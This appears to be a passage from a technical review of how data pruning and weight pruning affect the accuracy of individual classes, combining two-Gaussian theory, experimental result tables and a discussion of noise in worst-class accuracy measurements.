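When the training data contains equal numbers of examples from each class, the classifier's error on the hard class is two and a half times its error on the easy class. Making the two errors equal requires twice as many hard examples as easy ones and lowers average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

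If the data start out balanced, a pruning method that keeps half of the examples could reach this ratio by keeping a third of the easy class and two thirds of the hard class. It could not reach the ratio while keeping more than 75% of the data, because at 75% it already keeps all of the hard class. Vysogorets and colleagues checked the result on ten simulated datasets of 400 points each. They pruned each dataset to half its size, choosing at random within each class, and on average the fitted threshold was close to the equalising one.

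Pruning in the opposite direction, so that two easy examples remain for each hard one, raises the hard class's error from 12.1% to 15.3%, but the average only from 8.5% to 8.9%. On balanced data, average error is lowest at a threshold of −0.17, and a small move from there in either direction lowers one class's error by nearly as much as it raises the other's. If the test set also contained two easy examples for each hard one, average error would fall from 7.3% to 6.8%.

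In this model, a shortage of examples also hurts the compact class, although it is the easier of the two. When the compact class is outnumbered ten to one, its error is 36%, compared with 23.5% for the spread-out class in the same position. The compact class occupies a narrow range that the other class also covers, and with enough examples the other class outnumbers it even there. Beyond a ratio of about 26 to 1, a classifier makes the fewest mistakes by never predicting the compact class.

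### Why the right class sizes are not enough

The derivation assumes that the examples kept from each class are a random sample of that class. Most pruning methods instead choose which examples to keep by score, so the class sizes alone don't determine the threshold.

Vysogorets and colleagues show this with the version of cluster-distance pruning described earlier, which deletes every example within a distance $M$ of its own class mean. This rule removes more of the easy class, and so it moves the class sizes in the desired direction. Yet the threshold stays where it was. The proof is short:

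1. Take any threshold $t$ between $\mu_0 + M$ and $\mu_1 - M$.
2. The easy examples that it misclassifies lie above $t$, so they are more than $M$ from their class mean and pruning has not removed any of them. The same is true of the misclassified hard examples, which lie below $t$.
3. The number of mistakes at $t$ is therefore $N_0R_0(t) + N_1R_1(t)$ both before and after pruning, where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the original class sizes.
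4. If the best threshold lies in this range before and after pruning, it must be the same threshold.

Pruning has removed only examples that the classifier already classified correctly, and in this range they do not affect the choice of threshold. The table compares three ways of deleting half of a balanced dataset, using the same means and standard deviations as before. The errors are for new, unpruned data.

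| Selection | Easy class keeps | Hard class keeps | Threshold | Easy-class error | Hard-class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 100% | 100% | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Delete examples near the class means | 36% | 64% | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Delete at random, with the same class shares | 36% | 64% | −0.31 | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Delete at random, in the ratio of standard deviations | 33% | 67% | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

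The second and third rows keep the same number of examples from each class. Random deletion removes some of the easy class's misclassified tail along with its other examples, so mistakes on that class count for less and the threshold moves towards it. Deleting examples near the means removes none from either tail.

Vysogorets and colleagues state that the proof assumes $M$ is small. In this example, the assumption fails soon after pruning passes half of the data. Deleting 60% leaves such a wide gap in the middle of the easy class that the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the remaining data is about −1.59, on the far side of the gap. That threshold would misclassify 88% of the easy class in unpruned data. Heavy pruning near the class means can therefore make the errors much worse, rather than leave them unchanged.

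A pruning rule can also remove more of the hard class without moving the threshold. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) considers a remedy for wrong labels in a two-Gaussian problem: train a classifier on all the data, discard the examples it misclassifies, and train again. In the balanced example above, this would delete 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy class. The original threshold classifies all the remaining examples correctly, and any other threshold would misclassify some, so the second classifier has the same error rate on each class as the first.

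If pruning keeps only the half of the examples nearest to their class means, the easy class extends from −1.46 to −0.54 and the hard class from 0.54 to 1.46. Any threshold between these ranges separates the remaining training examples perfectly. The hard class's error on new data could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 32%, depending on which threshold training produces.

### The case for random choice within classes

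These examples suggest deciding separately how many training examples to keep in each class and which ones to keep. Choosing at random within a class preserves that class's distribution, apart from sampling noise. Only the class proportions change, and their effect on the threshold is predictable. Choosing by score also changes the distributions within classes.

Experiments with deep networks agree with this fairly well. Vysogorets and colleagues recorded how many examples GraNd and the forgetting count kept from each class, then drew the same numbers at random. This often gave better worst-class accuracy than the original selections. They also compared random and score-based selection using the class quotas from their own method, DRoP, which gives larger quotas to classes with higher error. With half of CIFAR-100 kept, worst-class accuracy was 45.3% with random selection and 30.1% with GraNd.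 With 80% of the data kept, the advantage of random selection was much smaller, and on TinyImageNet the forgetting count did slightly better.

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, give a more general argument against selecting examples by score. They consider any method that scores each example separately and keeps those on one side of a cutoff. As the dataset grows, the distribution of the kept examples converges to the original distribution restricted to the region that passes the cutoff, so starting with more data doesn't recover examples outside that region. The distribution of a random subset converges to the full original distribution.

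Missing regions do not always matter, since a classifier might extrapolate to them correctly. Ayed and Hayou therefore ask whether, as the data grow without limit, the final model's error approaches the lowest error its type of model can reach. It does with random selection. For binary classification with a flexible enough model, they prove that it does not if the score uses labels, as EL2N and GraNd do, and the density is below some threshold. The result is weaker for scores that ignore labels. The relation between inputs and labels stays correct within the retained region, but the data contain no information about what lies outside it. For any score-based method, whether or not it uses labels, they can construct a dataset on which it does worse than random selection at low density.

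Ayed and Hayou's logistic-regression example shows how pruning goes wrong when the score uses the labels. Suppose that 90% of the examples in some region have label 1, and the scoring model has learned this proportion. Examples with label 1 then have an error of 0.1, and those with label 0 have an error of 0.9, so keeping the hardest examples favors label 0. When Ayed and Hayou kept only 20% of the data, each region retained only examples with its less likely label, which in effect swapped the two labels. A model trained on these examples learned the wrong rule, and starting from more data did not correct it.

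One proposed repair is to draw some of the kept examples at random from those the score rejected, and to give them more weight in training. If 20% of the data is kept and a tenth of the kept examples are drawn this way, each of them counts 41 times as much as one chosen by score. This weighting makes the training loss correct on average. In the logistic-regression example, GraNd with this repair needed a third to a half as many examples as random selection to reach the same error, but random selection was better when only 10% of the data was kept.

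That repair is meant to lower average error. In the two-Gaussian example, restoring the original distribution would return the threshold to −0.17 and the hard class's error to 12.1%. Random selection with unequal class quotas deliberately departs from the original distribution to lower the worst class's error, even though this slightly raises average error.

Some theory favours choosing examples by difficulty. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Data Selection under Weak Supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2024) select examples using their features and a preliminary model's predictions, without their labels. In an image-classification experiment, they got lower test error from well-chosen subsets as small as 40% of the data than from the whole dataset. They also prove that weighting the selected examples to undo the selection, as the repair above does, can be much worse than leaving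 them unweighted.

This does not contradict the result about label-based scores. A central assumption in this part of Kolossov and colleagues' analysis is that, at the best parameter values, the model's errors average out to zero for every input. Selecting examples by input then leaves those values unchanged, and a good selection can make the estimate of them more precise. Selecting by label breaks the assumption because it changes which labels are common at a given input. Even when selection ignores labels, easier examples can be preferable to harder ones if data are scarce, as Sorscher and colleagues found and Kolossov and colleagues confirmed.

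*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) has the most extreme result in favour of hard examples. For a linear classifier trained with squared loss on data with no label errors and far more examples than input dimensions, it is best to keep only the hardest examples, about two per dimension. With 40 dimensions, that means about 80 examples, whether the original dataset had ten thousand or a million. Average error then falls in proportion to $1/P$ as the number of original examples $P$ grows, instead of $1/\sqrt{P}$.

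Two features of that setting limit its relevance here. First, it ranks examples by difficulty using the true boundary, which a real query model would only approximate. If the training labels come from an imperfect source, keeping the easy examples can become the better choice, as Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) prove in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* for the case where the pruning model is excellent. Second, the two classes are mirror images of each other, and the boundary always passes through the point midway between them. Both classes therefore have the same error under any pruning method, so the theory cannot show one class gaining at the other's expense.

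The case for choosing examples at random is thus strongest when the aim is to control class errors, labels are noisy or classes overlap, and little data remains. Choosing harder examples more often, without excluding the others, may still help. RCAP, the dynamic method of Hassan and colleagues, draws a new sample from each class at every epoch and is more likely to pick examples with higher loss. They report that it gives better worst-group accuracy than DRoP.

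### What the two-Gaussian model leaves out

Vysogorets and colleagues show that the one-dimensional results carry over to any number of dimensions if each class is isotropic, meaning that it spreads equally in all directions. The best boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the class means, and only its position along that line depends on the class sizes. Their analysis does not cover classes that are stretched in different directions, where the boundary's best angle can also depend on the class sizes.

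Using a single threshold also loses little accuracy in the worked example. An ideal rule would assign everything below −3.16 to the hard class as well, because that class has the longer tails, but fewer than one in 50,000 hard examples lie there. Real classes can have far more complicated distributions.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that the classifier minimises the number of mistakes. Neural networks usually minimise cross-entropy, and correctly classified examples also contribute to that loss. Deleting examples near the class means could therefore move a network's boundary somewhat, even at pruning rates that leave the threshold fixed in the proof.

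Large networks can also fit every training example correctly, and many possible boundaries do this. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) study this case for linear classifiers in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* Training with the logistic loss then leads to the boundary with the largest margin, which in one dimension is halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. Class size affects the boundary only by changing how far these extreme examples are from their class means. Among 100 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and among 10,000 draws it is about 3.9. The larger class therefore extends further towards the smaller one, which moves the boundary about 0.7 standard deviations in that direction.

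Randomly cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one removes this shift. But Chaudhuri and colleagues find that cutting makes no difference for classes with sharp edges, such as uniform distributions, because large and small samples both reach nearly to the edge. In a network trained on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, they found that the main learned features had tails unlike those of a uniform distribution. This suggests that class sizes matter in practice, though the exact ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ no longer follows. Deleting examples near the class means has no effect in this setting as long as the extreme examples remain.

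The model also assumes there is enough data to find the best threshold, so its predicted errors depend only on the ratio of the class sizes and are the same for 300 examples as for 300,000. In a real problem, removing data makes the boundary less accurate for every class, and a class that gets a larger share of a very small dataset may still have too few examples.

Most importantly, the worked example fixes each example's position on the line in advance. A deep network has to learn the features that separate the classes, and pruning removes some of the examples it would learn them from. In the worked example, a hard class outnumbered 100 to 1 still has 64% accuracy, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the ratio and the feature $x$ remains just as informative. A network with only a few images of a class may never learn the features that distinguish it, and adjusting the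 boundary would then not help. Dynamic Uncertainty removed every image of some CIFAR-100 classes, which left the network no examples of those classes to learn from.

A network trained on several rare classes can also lose the ability to tell them apart. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified network in which the last layer has one weight vector for each class and the features that feed into it can vary freely. Fang and colleagues prove that when the ratio of examples in each large class to examples in each small class exceeds a certain threshold, the weight vectors of all the small classes become identical, so the network gives those classes the same score for every image. They call this minority collapse, and they observed it in a VGG-13 network trained on parts of CIFAR-10, with seven classes of 5,000 images and three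 smaller ones. The collapse occurred close to the predicted ratio, and the weight vectors of the small classes began to converge at lower ratios.

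## How much accuracy individual classes have lost in experiments

A class can lose accuracy after pruning for two reasons. The final model has fewer examples to learn from, whichever ones they are, and the selection method may have kept examples that serve the class badly. Random pruning, which keeps nearly the same share of every class, shows the first loss by itself. If $r$ is the accuracy of a class, then

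$$r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{pruned}} = (r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{random}}) + (r_{\text{random}} - r_{\text{pruned}})$$

where the random and pruned models train on the same number of examples. The first bracket is the cost of having less data. The second is what the selection method adds, and it is negative if the method does better than random pruning. A study with no random baseline can blame a method for losses that any pruning would have caused.

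### Random and score-based pruning

The main evidence comes from Vysogorets and colleagues, who compared random pruning with EL2N, GraNd, the forgetting count, Dynamic Uncertainty and a greedy method that picks images to cover the network's internal representation of the data. They trained four standard convolutional networks: VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For EL2N and GraNd, they averaged the scores of five query models, each trained for a tenth of a normal run. For the forgetting count and Dynamic Uncertainty, they used one complete run each. They averaged each accuracy over three runs of the final model.

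The table shows the exact figures reported for random pruning, GraNd and the forgetting count, all without class quotas. Each entry gives worst-class accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Density | Random | GraNd | Forgetting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (full data: 84.8 (92.8)) | 80% | 82.2 (91.7) | 85.1 (92.7) | 85.0 (92.4) |
| | 50% | 80.1 (89.6) | 83.6 (91.9) | 84.2 (91.5) |
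| | 30% | 75.5 (86.8) | 77.0 (87.6) | 79.1 (87.2) |
| CIFAR-100 (full data: 35.8 (70.0)) | 80% | 33.0 (68.2) | 39.0 (69.3) | 33.3 (69.4) |
| | 50% | 30.1 (64.8) | 31.7 (58.5) | 34.0 (65.2) |
| | 30% | 24.7 (59.1) | 12.3 (40.4) | 26.3 (56.1) |
| TinyImageNet (full data: 17.8 (61.6)) | 80% | 17.3 (59.7) | 15.8 (60.0) | 15.2 (60.2) |
| | 50% | 10.0 (53.6) | 12.4 (48.7) | 9.5 (48.1) |
| | 30% | 8.7 (47.8) | 1.0 (30.4) | 1.0 (25.9) |

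At 30% density, the two parts of the loss differ considerably between datasets. The figures below are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the method did better than random pruning.

| Dataset | Measure | Lost with random pruning | Added by GraNd | Added by the forgetting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Worst class | 9.3 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| | Average | 6.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst class | 11.1 | 12.4 | −1.6 |
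| | Average | 10.9 | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Worst class | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| | Average | 13.8 | 17.4 | 21.9 |

Weak classes lose a large share of their accuracy even when pruning removes examples at random. On CIFAR-100, the worst class and the average lose about the same number of percentage points, but the worst class started much lower, so it loses 31% of its accuracy while the average loses 16%. On TinyImageNet, the worst class loses about half of its accuracy.

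On CIFAR-100, GraNd roughly doubles the worst class's accuracy loss, but it does even more damage to the average, which ends up 18.7 points below random pruning. At this density, GraNd is a poor method for most classes rather than one that sacrifices weak classes for strong ones, and the problem is visible in the average alone. The same is true of both methods on TinyImageNet, where the worst class has almost no accuracy left to lose.

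GraNd removes more examples from easy classes, so the class with 12.3% accuracy could be one that the full-data model classified well. The published figures don't track each class's accuracy before and after pruning, so they can't be used to calculate how much each class lost.

Xu and colleagues found a similar collapse in average accuracy with a different network, ResNet-18. When they removed 70% of CIFAR-100, random pruning reached 66.3%, against 48.5% for the forgetting count, 38.5% for AUM and 35.0% for EL2N. The forgetting count was 17.8 points below random pruning here, but only 3 points below it in the CIFAR-100 experiments by Vysogorets and colleagues, so its performance may depend on the network or the training procedure. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more between classes as the pruning rate rose.

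Dynamic Uncertainty is the method whose average accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. Vysogorets and colleagues judged it arguably the best method on average accuracy for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on worst-class accuracy and on both measures of spread. This is consistent with its deletion of whole CIFAR-100 classes. Its average accuracy is not always high, either. In the ImageNet experiments of Xu and colleagues, it reached 66.4% with half of the data removed, while random pruning reached 71.1%.

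The choice of network can affect worst-class accuracy about as much as heavy pruning does. When Vysogorets and colleagues trained a much larger network, Wide-ResNet-101, on all of CIFAR-100, its average accuracy was 4 points higher than VGG-19's and its worst-class accuracy was almost 10 points higher. That is close to the 11.1 points VGG-19's worst class lost when random pruning removed 70% of the data. Worst-class figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the networks match.

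### When pruning helps weak classes

Ordinary pruning had its most favourable result in the 80% row for CIFAR-100, where GraNd raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0%, while random pruning lowered it to 33.0%. Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

According to Vysogorets and colleagues, the earlier paper *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and colleagues, 2023) also found that keeping 80% to 90% of the data with EL2N pruning improved the accuracy of under-performing classes compared with training on the full dataset. This is plausible because EL2N pruning keeps the hardest examples, so a mild cut removes little from the hard classes and raises their share of the training data.

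Compared with training on the full dataset, pruning with GraNd to 80% density helped the worst class on CIFAR-100, made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (85.1% against 84.8%) and did not help on TinyImageNet (15.8% against 17.8%). At 50% density, both GraNd and the forgetting count gave lower worst-class accuracy than the full data on all three datasets.

The benefit lasts longer when the methods are compared with random pruning. Both methods had higher worst-class accuracy than random pruning at all three densities on CIFAR-10, and at 80% and 50% on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, GraNd did better than random pruning at 50% but worse at 80%. Someone who has to delete half of CIFAR-100 could therefore reasonably choose the forgetting count over random pruning to protect the weakest class, although deleting nothing would be slightly better.

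The number of images left per class may matter more than the density. At 30% density, CIFAR-10 keeps an average of 1,500 images per class, and both scores still do better than random pruning. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet keep an average of only 150, and GraNd fails on both datasets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their number of classes and Vysogorets and colleagues used a different network for each.

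Sorscher and colleagues found that when they kept 80% of ImageNet's images, most class accuracies stayed close to those of the full-data model, and the weakest classes lost very little. They may have guaranteed every class a minimum number of images in this comparison, as they did in their main ImageNet experiments. If so, the result tells us little about pruning without that minimum. It is still some evidence that removing a fifth of a large dataset doesn't have to lower accuracy much for weak classes.

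### Static and dynamic methods

Hassan and colleagues tested more recent methods, and some of their results are much more alarming. Two of the methods without class quotas are static: CCS, which samples across the range of difficulty, and TDDS, which scores examples by how their gradients vary over a training run. The others are dynamic:

- UCB rates examples by uncertainty and sometimes tries out others.
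- InfoBatch skips some low-loss examples at random in each epoch and gives the remaining low-loss examples more weight, to keep the expected gradient the same.
- RS2, short for repeated random sampling, draws a new random subset in every epoch. Hassan and colleagues ran it with and without replacement.

For the static methods, Hassan and colleagues used the same network to score the data and to train on the pruned set, which they call the best case for these methods. The table again shows the worst accuracy with the average in brackets. iNaturalist is a collection of more than 600,000 nature photographs, which they divided into 13 broad groups of organisms. The groups range in size from 381 to 196,613 images.

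| Method | CIFAR-100, 90% removed | ImageNet, 50% removed | iNaturalist, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 55.0 (77.9) | 20.7 (84.5) | 69.7 (83.6) |
| CCS (static) | 7.0 (35.4) | 0.0 (74.8) | 56.6 (79.7) |
| TDDS (static) | 5.3 (41.0) | 0.0 (78.8) | 0.0 (63.2) |
| UCB (dynamic) | 14.3 (40.0) | 0.0 (80.2) | 0.0 (7.7) |
| InfoBatch (dynamic) | 46.7 (71.9) | 18.7 (84.4) | 5.5 (70.7) |
| RS2 with replacement (dynamic) | 35.7 (66.9) | 22.7 (84.2) | 3.4 (70.4) |
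| RS2 without replacement (dynamic) | 35.3 (66.6) | 19.3 (84.3) | 0.7 (70.3) |

On ImageNet, models trained on data pruned with CCS, TDDS or UCB got every example wrong in at least one class, although their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. With the two versions of RS2, worst-class accuracy was almost the same as with training on the full dataset. It was still 19% and 23% when Hassan and colleagues raised the pruning rate to 90%.

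Two methods can also have nearly the same average accuracy but very different accuracy on the weakest class. With 70% of CIFAR-100 removed, CCS and TDDS both averaged about 64.9%, but worst-class accuracy was 34.7% with CCS and 23.3% with TDDS.

The ImageNet zeros may not be the normal effect of static pruning. For ImageNet, Hassan and colleagues trained only two new layers, for ten epochs, on top of DINOv2, a pretrained network whose weights they left fixed. In this setting CCS lost 9.7 points of average accuracy at 50% density, compared with 3.5 points in the ImageNet experiments of Xu and colleagues. DRoP also had a worst-class accuracy of zero on ImageNet at every pruning rate, even though it sets class quotas, so a lack of quotas cannot fully explain the zeros. UCB, which is a dynamic method, also had a worst-class accuracy of zero.

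The comparison also lacks a static random baseline. CCS selects by score and never changes its subset, and RS2 does neither, so the table can't show which difference lowered accuracy. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026), a study of pruning with wrong labels, isolates the second difference, but only for average accuracy. It compares one fixed random subset of CIFAR-10 with random subsets that change during training. With 30% removed and correct labels, the fixed subset reached 94.6% and the changing one 94.8%. With heavily corrupted labels (a noise level of 0.8), the fixed subset reached 57.6% and the changing one 64.8%, against 65.6% for all the data. Across eight label settings, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points with the fixed subset and 0.6 with the changing one.

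### Why changing the subset can protect a class

A changing subset lets the model train on far more distinct images with the same amount of computation. At 10% density, a fixed random subset of CIFAR-100 has about 50 images per class, and the model trains on each of them 200 times in a 200-epoch run. With RS2, it trains on all 500 images in each class about 20 times each, so the total per class, counting repeats, is still about 10,000.

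If the draws in different epochs are independent, the chance that an image appears at least once in $T$ epochs at density $d$ is

$$1 - (1-d)^T$$

In the ten-epoch ImageNet runs, the expected share of training examples that RS2 uses at least once is 99.9% at 50% density and 65% at 10% density. RS2 therefore deletes very little in the long run. *OrderDP* (2026), another paper on dynamic pruning, describes RS2's benefit as reaching a given accuracy sooner, which is a different goal from storing less data.

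Random redrawing also gives every part of every class a chance of selection, so it never permanently excludes a region of a class, as a score cutoff can. Dynamic methods that select by score may lose this protection: if the rule mostly selects the same kinds of image in every epoch, the training data stays as skewed as with a static subset. This might explain UCB's results on ImageNet, though Hassan and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

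Redrawing the subset doesn't help a rare class that needs more training. On iNaturalist, RS2 keeps the full dataset's ratio of about 516 to 1 between the largest and smallest groups. A model trained on the full dataset got 69.7% on its worst group despite that ratio, but RS2 reduces the amount of training. Hassan and colleagues trained for only five epochs on this dataset, so the smallest group's images come up about 1,900 times with the full data and about 190 times at a pruning rate of 90%.

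| iNaturalist removed | Views of the smallest group's images | Worst group, RS2 with replacement | Worst group, RS2 without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,905 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | about 950 | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| 70% | about 570 | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 80% | about 380 | 40.4% | 37.7% |
| 90% | about 190 | 3.4% | 0.7% |

Networks tend to learn rare classes late, and these runs probably ended before that happened. The number of distinct images may also have mattered, since five independent draws of 10% cover only 41% of a group's images. Hassan and colleagues don't identify the worst group, but it is probably the smallest.

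CCS trained for the same five epochs and still got 56.6% on its worst group, whereas TDDS, which is also static, got zero. CCS gives each band of difficulty an equal budget, which would preserve a larger share of the small groups if most of their images scored as hard. Hassan and colleagues attribute CCS's good results on imbalanced data to a more balanced selection, but they don't report group sizes after pruning. UCB's average of 7.7% is one in 13, which is what a model gets by assigning every photograph to the same group, so the training itself failed.

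On this evidence, a weak class's accuracy does not depend only on whether the pruning method is static or dynamic. Redrawing the kept examples at random works well when classes are similar in size and training is long enough, or when a pretrained network has already learned useful features. When some classes are very rare and training is short, a static method that happens to favour those classes can do much better.

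### How chance lowers the worst-class figure

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to come out too low. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of exactly 70% on each of 100 classes, and the test has 50 images per class. The measured accuracy of one class then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The lowest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst class would seem to have an accuracy of about 54%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 53%. The best class would seem to have about 85%, for a gap of 32 points between classes that are equally accurate. With 100 test images per class, the expected minimum would still be only 58%.

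The example is close to the CIFAR-100 experiment. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of each test set for validation, which leaves about 50 images per class on CIFAR-100 and about 25 on TinyImageNet. The table compares the measured worst-class accuracy for the full data with the worst-class accuracy that chance alone would produce if all classes were equally accurate. The ImageNet figures are from Hassan and colleagues.

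| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | Average accuracy | Expected minimum if all classes were equal | Measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | 92.8% | 91% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 70.0% | 53% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 25 | 61.6% | 34% | 17.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 84.5% | 66% | 20.7% |

Every measured minimum is well below the expected one, so the classes do differ. Subtracting the expected shortfall from the measured figures would be a mistake, though, because a class far weaker than the rest will nearly always be the minimum, and its measured accuracy will be about right on average. The bias is largest when many classes are close to the bottom, so a method that makes classes more equal can look less successful than it is.

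Small differences between methods deserve little weight. GraNd's improvement of 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 at 80% density amounts to fewer than two of the 50 test images. The apparent losses on TinyImageNet at the same density, 2.0 points for GraNd and 2.6 for the forgetting count, each amount to less than one image out of 25. Averaging over three runs reduces the variation that comes from training, but not the variation that comes from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. Some of that remaining variation cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but the published figures don't show how much.

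The evidence is stronger for GraNd's large drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 30% density. Its accuracy on the worst class is 12.4 points below that of random pruning, or about six images, and its average accuracy, which is measured on all the test images, is even further below.

A worst-class accuracy of zero on ImageNet shows that at least one class has very low accuracy, but not how many do. If a model's true accuracy on a class is 5%, it has an 8% chance of misclassifying all 50 of that class's test images. With 30 such classes, there is about a 90% chance that at least one scores zero. The 9.7-point fall in CCS's average accuracy doesn't settle this either, because it could come from a small loss in every class or from about 115 classes of average accuracy falling to zero.

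Chance can also make weak classes seem to improve. The ten classes with the lowest accuracy in one trained model will include some that scored lower by chance in that run, and a second model trained on the same data would probably do better on them. Any finding that pruning helps under-performing classes, like that of Pote and colleagues, needs a second model trained on the full data as a control.

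A study should report the accuracy, density and number of test images for every class, along with a static random baseline at the same density and with the same amount of training. Repeated runs on the full data would show how much worst-class accuracy varies without pruning, and naming the worst class in each run would show whether it is always the same one.

Averaging over the lowest tenth of classes would also help, because the result is less noisy. In the example above, it depends on 500 test images instead of 50. This average is also biased, however, and its expected value is about 58% when every class has a true accuracy of 70%. To remove the bias, researchers can use half of the test images to find the weakest classes and the other half to measure them. In the example, that would give 70% on average, but with more noise because only 25 images per class are left for the measurement.

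## How removing data differs from removing a network's weights

Data pruning trains the whole network on fewer examples, whereas weight pruning sets some of the network's weights to zero. Weight pruning makes the finished model smaller and can reduce the computation needed to run it. The fraction of weights removed is called the sparsity, so a network at 90% sparsity has a tenth of its weights left. The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, either gradually during training or afterwards, followed by more training (fine-tuning).

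Both kinds of pruning can damage some classes while average accuracy barely changes. Researchers documented this for weight pruning first.

### Early evidence of unequal losses

Two networks trained in the same way differ on many classes by chance. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, therefore trained 30 networks at each sparsity and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed relative to the average. On ImageNet, as sparsity increased, the number of classes with a statistically significant change grew much faster than average accuracy fell.

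| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The tests used a 5% significance level, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the result at 30% is weak evidence. The later counts are far above what chance would produce. The counts include classes that gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, no more than two of the ten classes changed significantly at any sparsity.

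Hooker and colleagues also looked for images whose most common prediction changed after pruning. When 90% of the weights were removed, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set, and even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. Volunteers judged that 44% of the affected images required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others, and that 20% had wrong or inadequate labels, again compared with 9%. Like images with high difficulty scores, the affected images included both hard cases and labelling errors.

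A second study, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training data and blond men 0.85%. With 95% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The study reports relative changes in error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

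| Group | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy at 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% |
| Other women | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Other men | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the networks' rate of wrongly labelling men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. Those increases are only 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy for blond people fell by far more. Blond women lost more percentage points than blond men (7.7 against 5.3), but blond men lost a larger share of their accuracy (14% against 10%).

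In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) fitted a regression to 120,906 pruned models, covering four network designs and eight image datasets, to predict each class's accuracy after pruning. The predictors were the class's accuracy before pruning, the sparsity, the class's share of the training data and the average entropy of its images, with controls for the dataset, network and pruning method. Entropy here measures the variety of pixel values within an image, so it is a crude proxy for how hard a class is to recognise. Rarer classes and classes with higher entropy had lower accuracy after pruning. The regression explained about 75% of the variation, though Paganini notes that a linear regression does not quite suit accuracies, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

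Unequal losses do not require unequal class sizes. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, studied datasets with balanced classes and measured how far each class's accuracy $r_c$ was from the average $A$, as a fraction of the average:

$$\bar B_c = \frac{r_c - A}{A}$$

Good and colleagues give an example in which two classes have accuracies of 90% and 70% before pruning and 70% and 50% after it. The gap is 20 points both times, but each class's relative distance from the average grows from 1/8 to 1/6. They call this intensification.

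They trained 30 models for each combination of network and dataset. Removing most of the weights, up to 98%, tended to widen relative gaps, while removing fewer narrowed them. Removing weights at random never widened the gaps, so a fall in average accuracy does not by itself widen them. They also proposed Undecayed Pruning, which ranks weights by their estimated effect on the loss, excluding the part of the loss that penalises large weights. This method reduced the widening somewhat.

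Chance may explain part of the narrowing at low sparsity, since classes that did badly by luck in one run tend to improve in the next. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, found that fine-tuning without pruning changed class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and that pruning to 70% sparsity changed them by a further 5.7.

### Why the same weight change costs groups different amounts

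Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the inequality by looking at how each group's loss responds to a change in the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before pruning and $\bar\theta$ the weights after it. The increase in the average loss of group $a$ is at most

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|^2 + \text{smaller terms}$$

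Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. $H_a$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda(H_a)$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. The argument has four steps:

1. Pruning changes the weights once for everyone, so $\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|$ is the same for every group. Only the gradient and the curvature can make the bounds differ.
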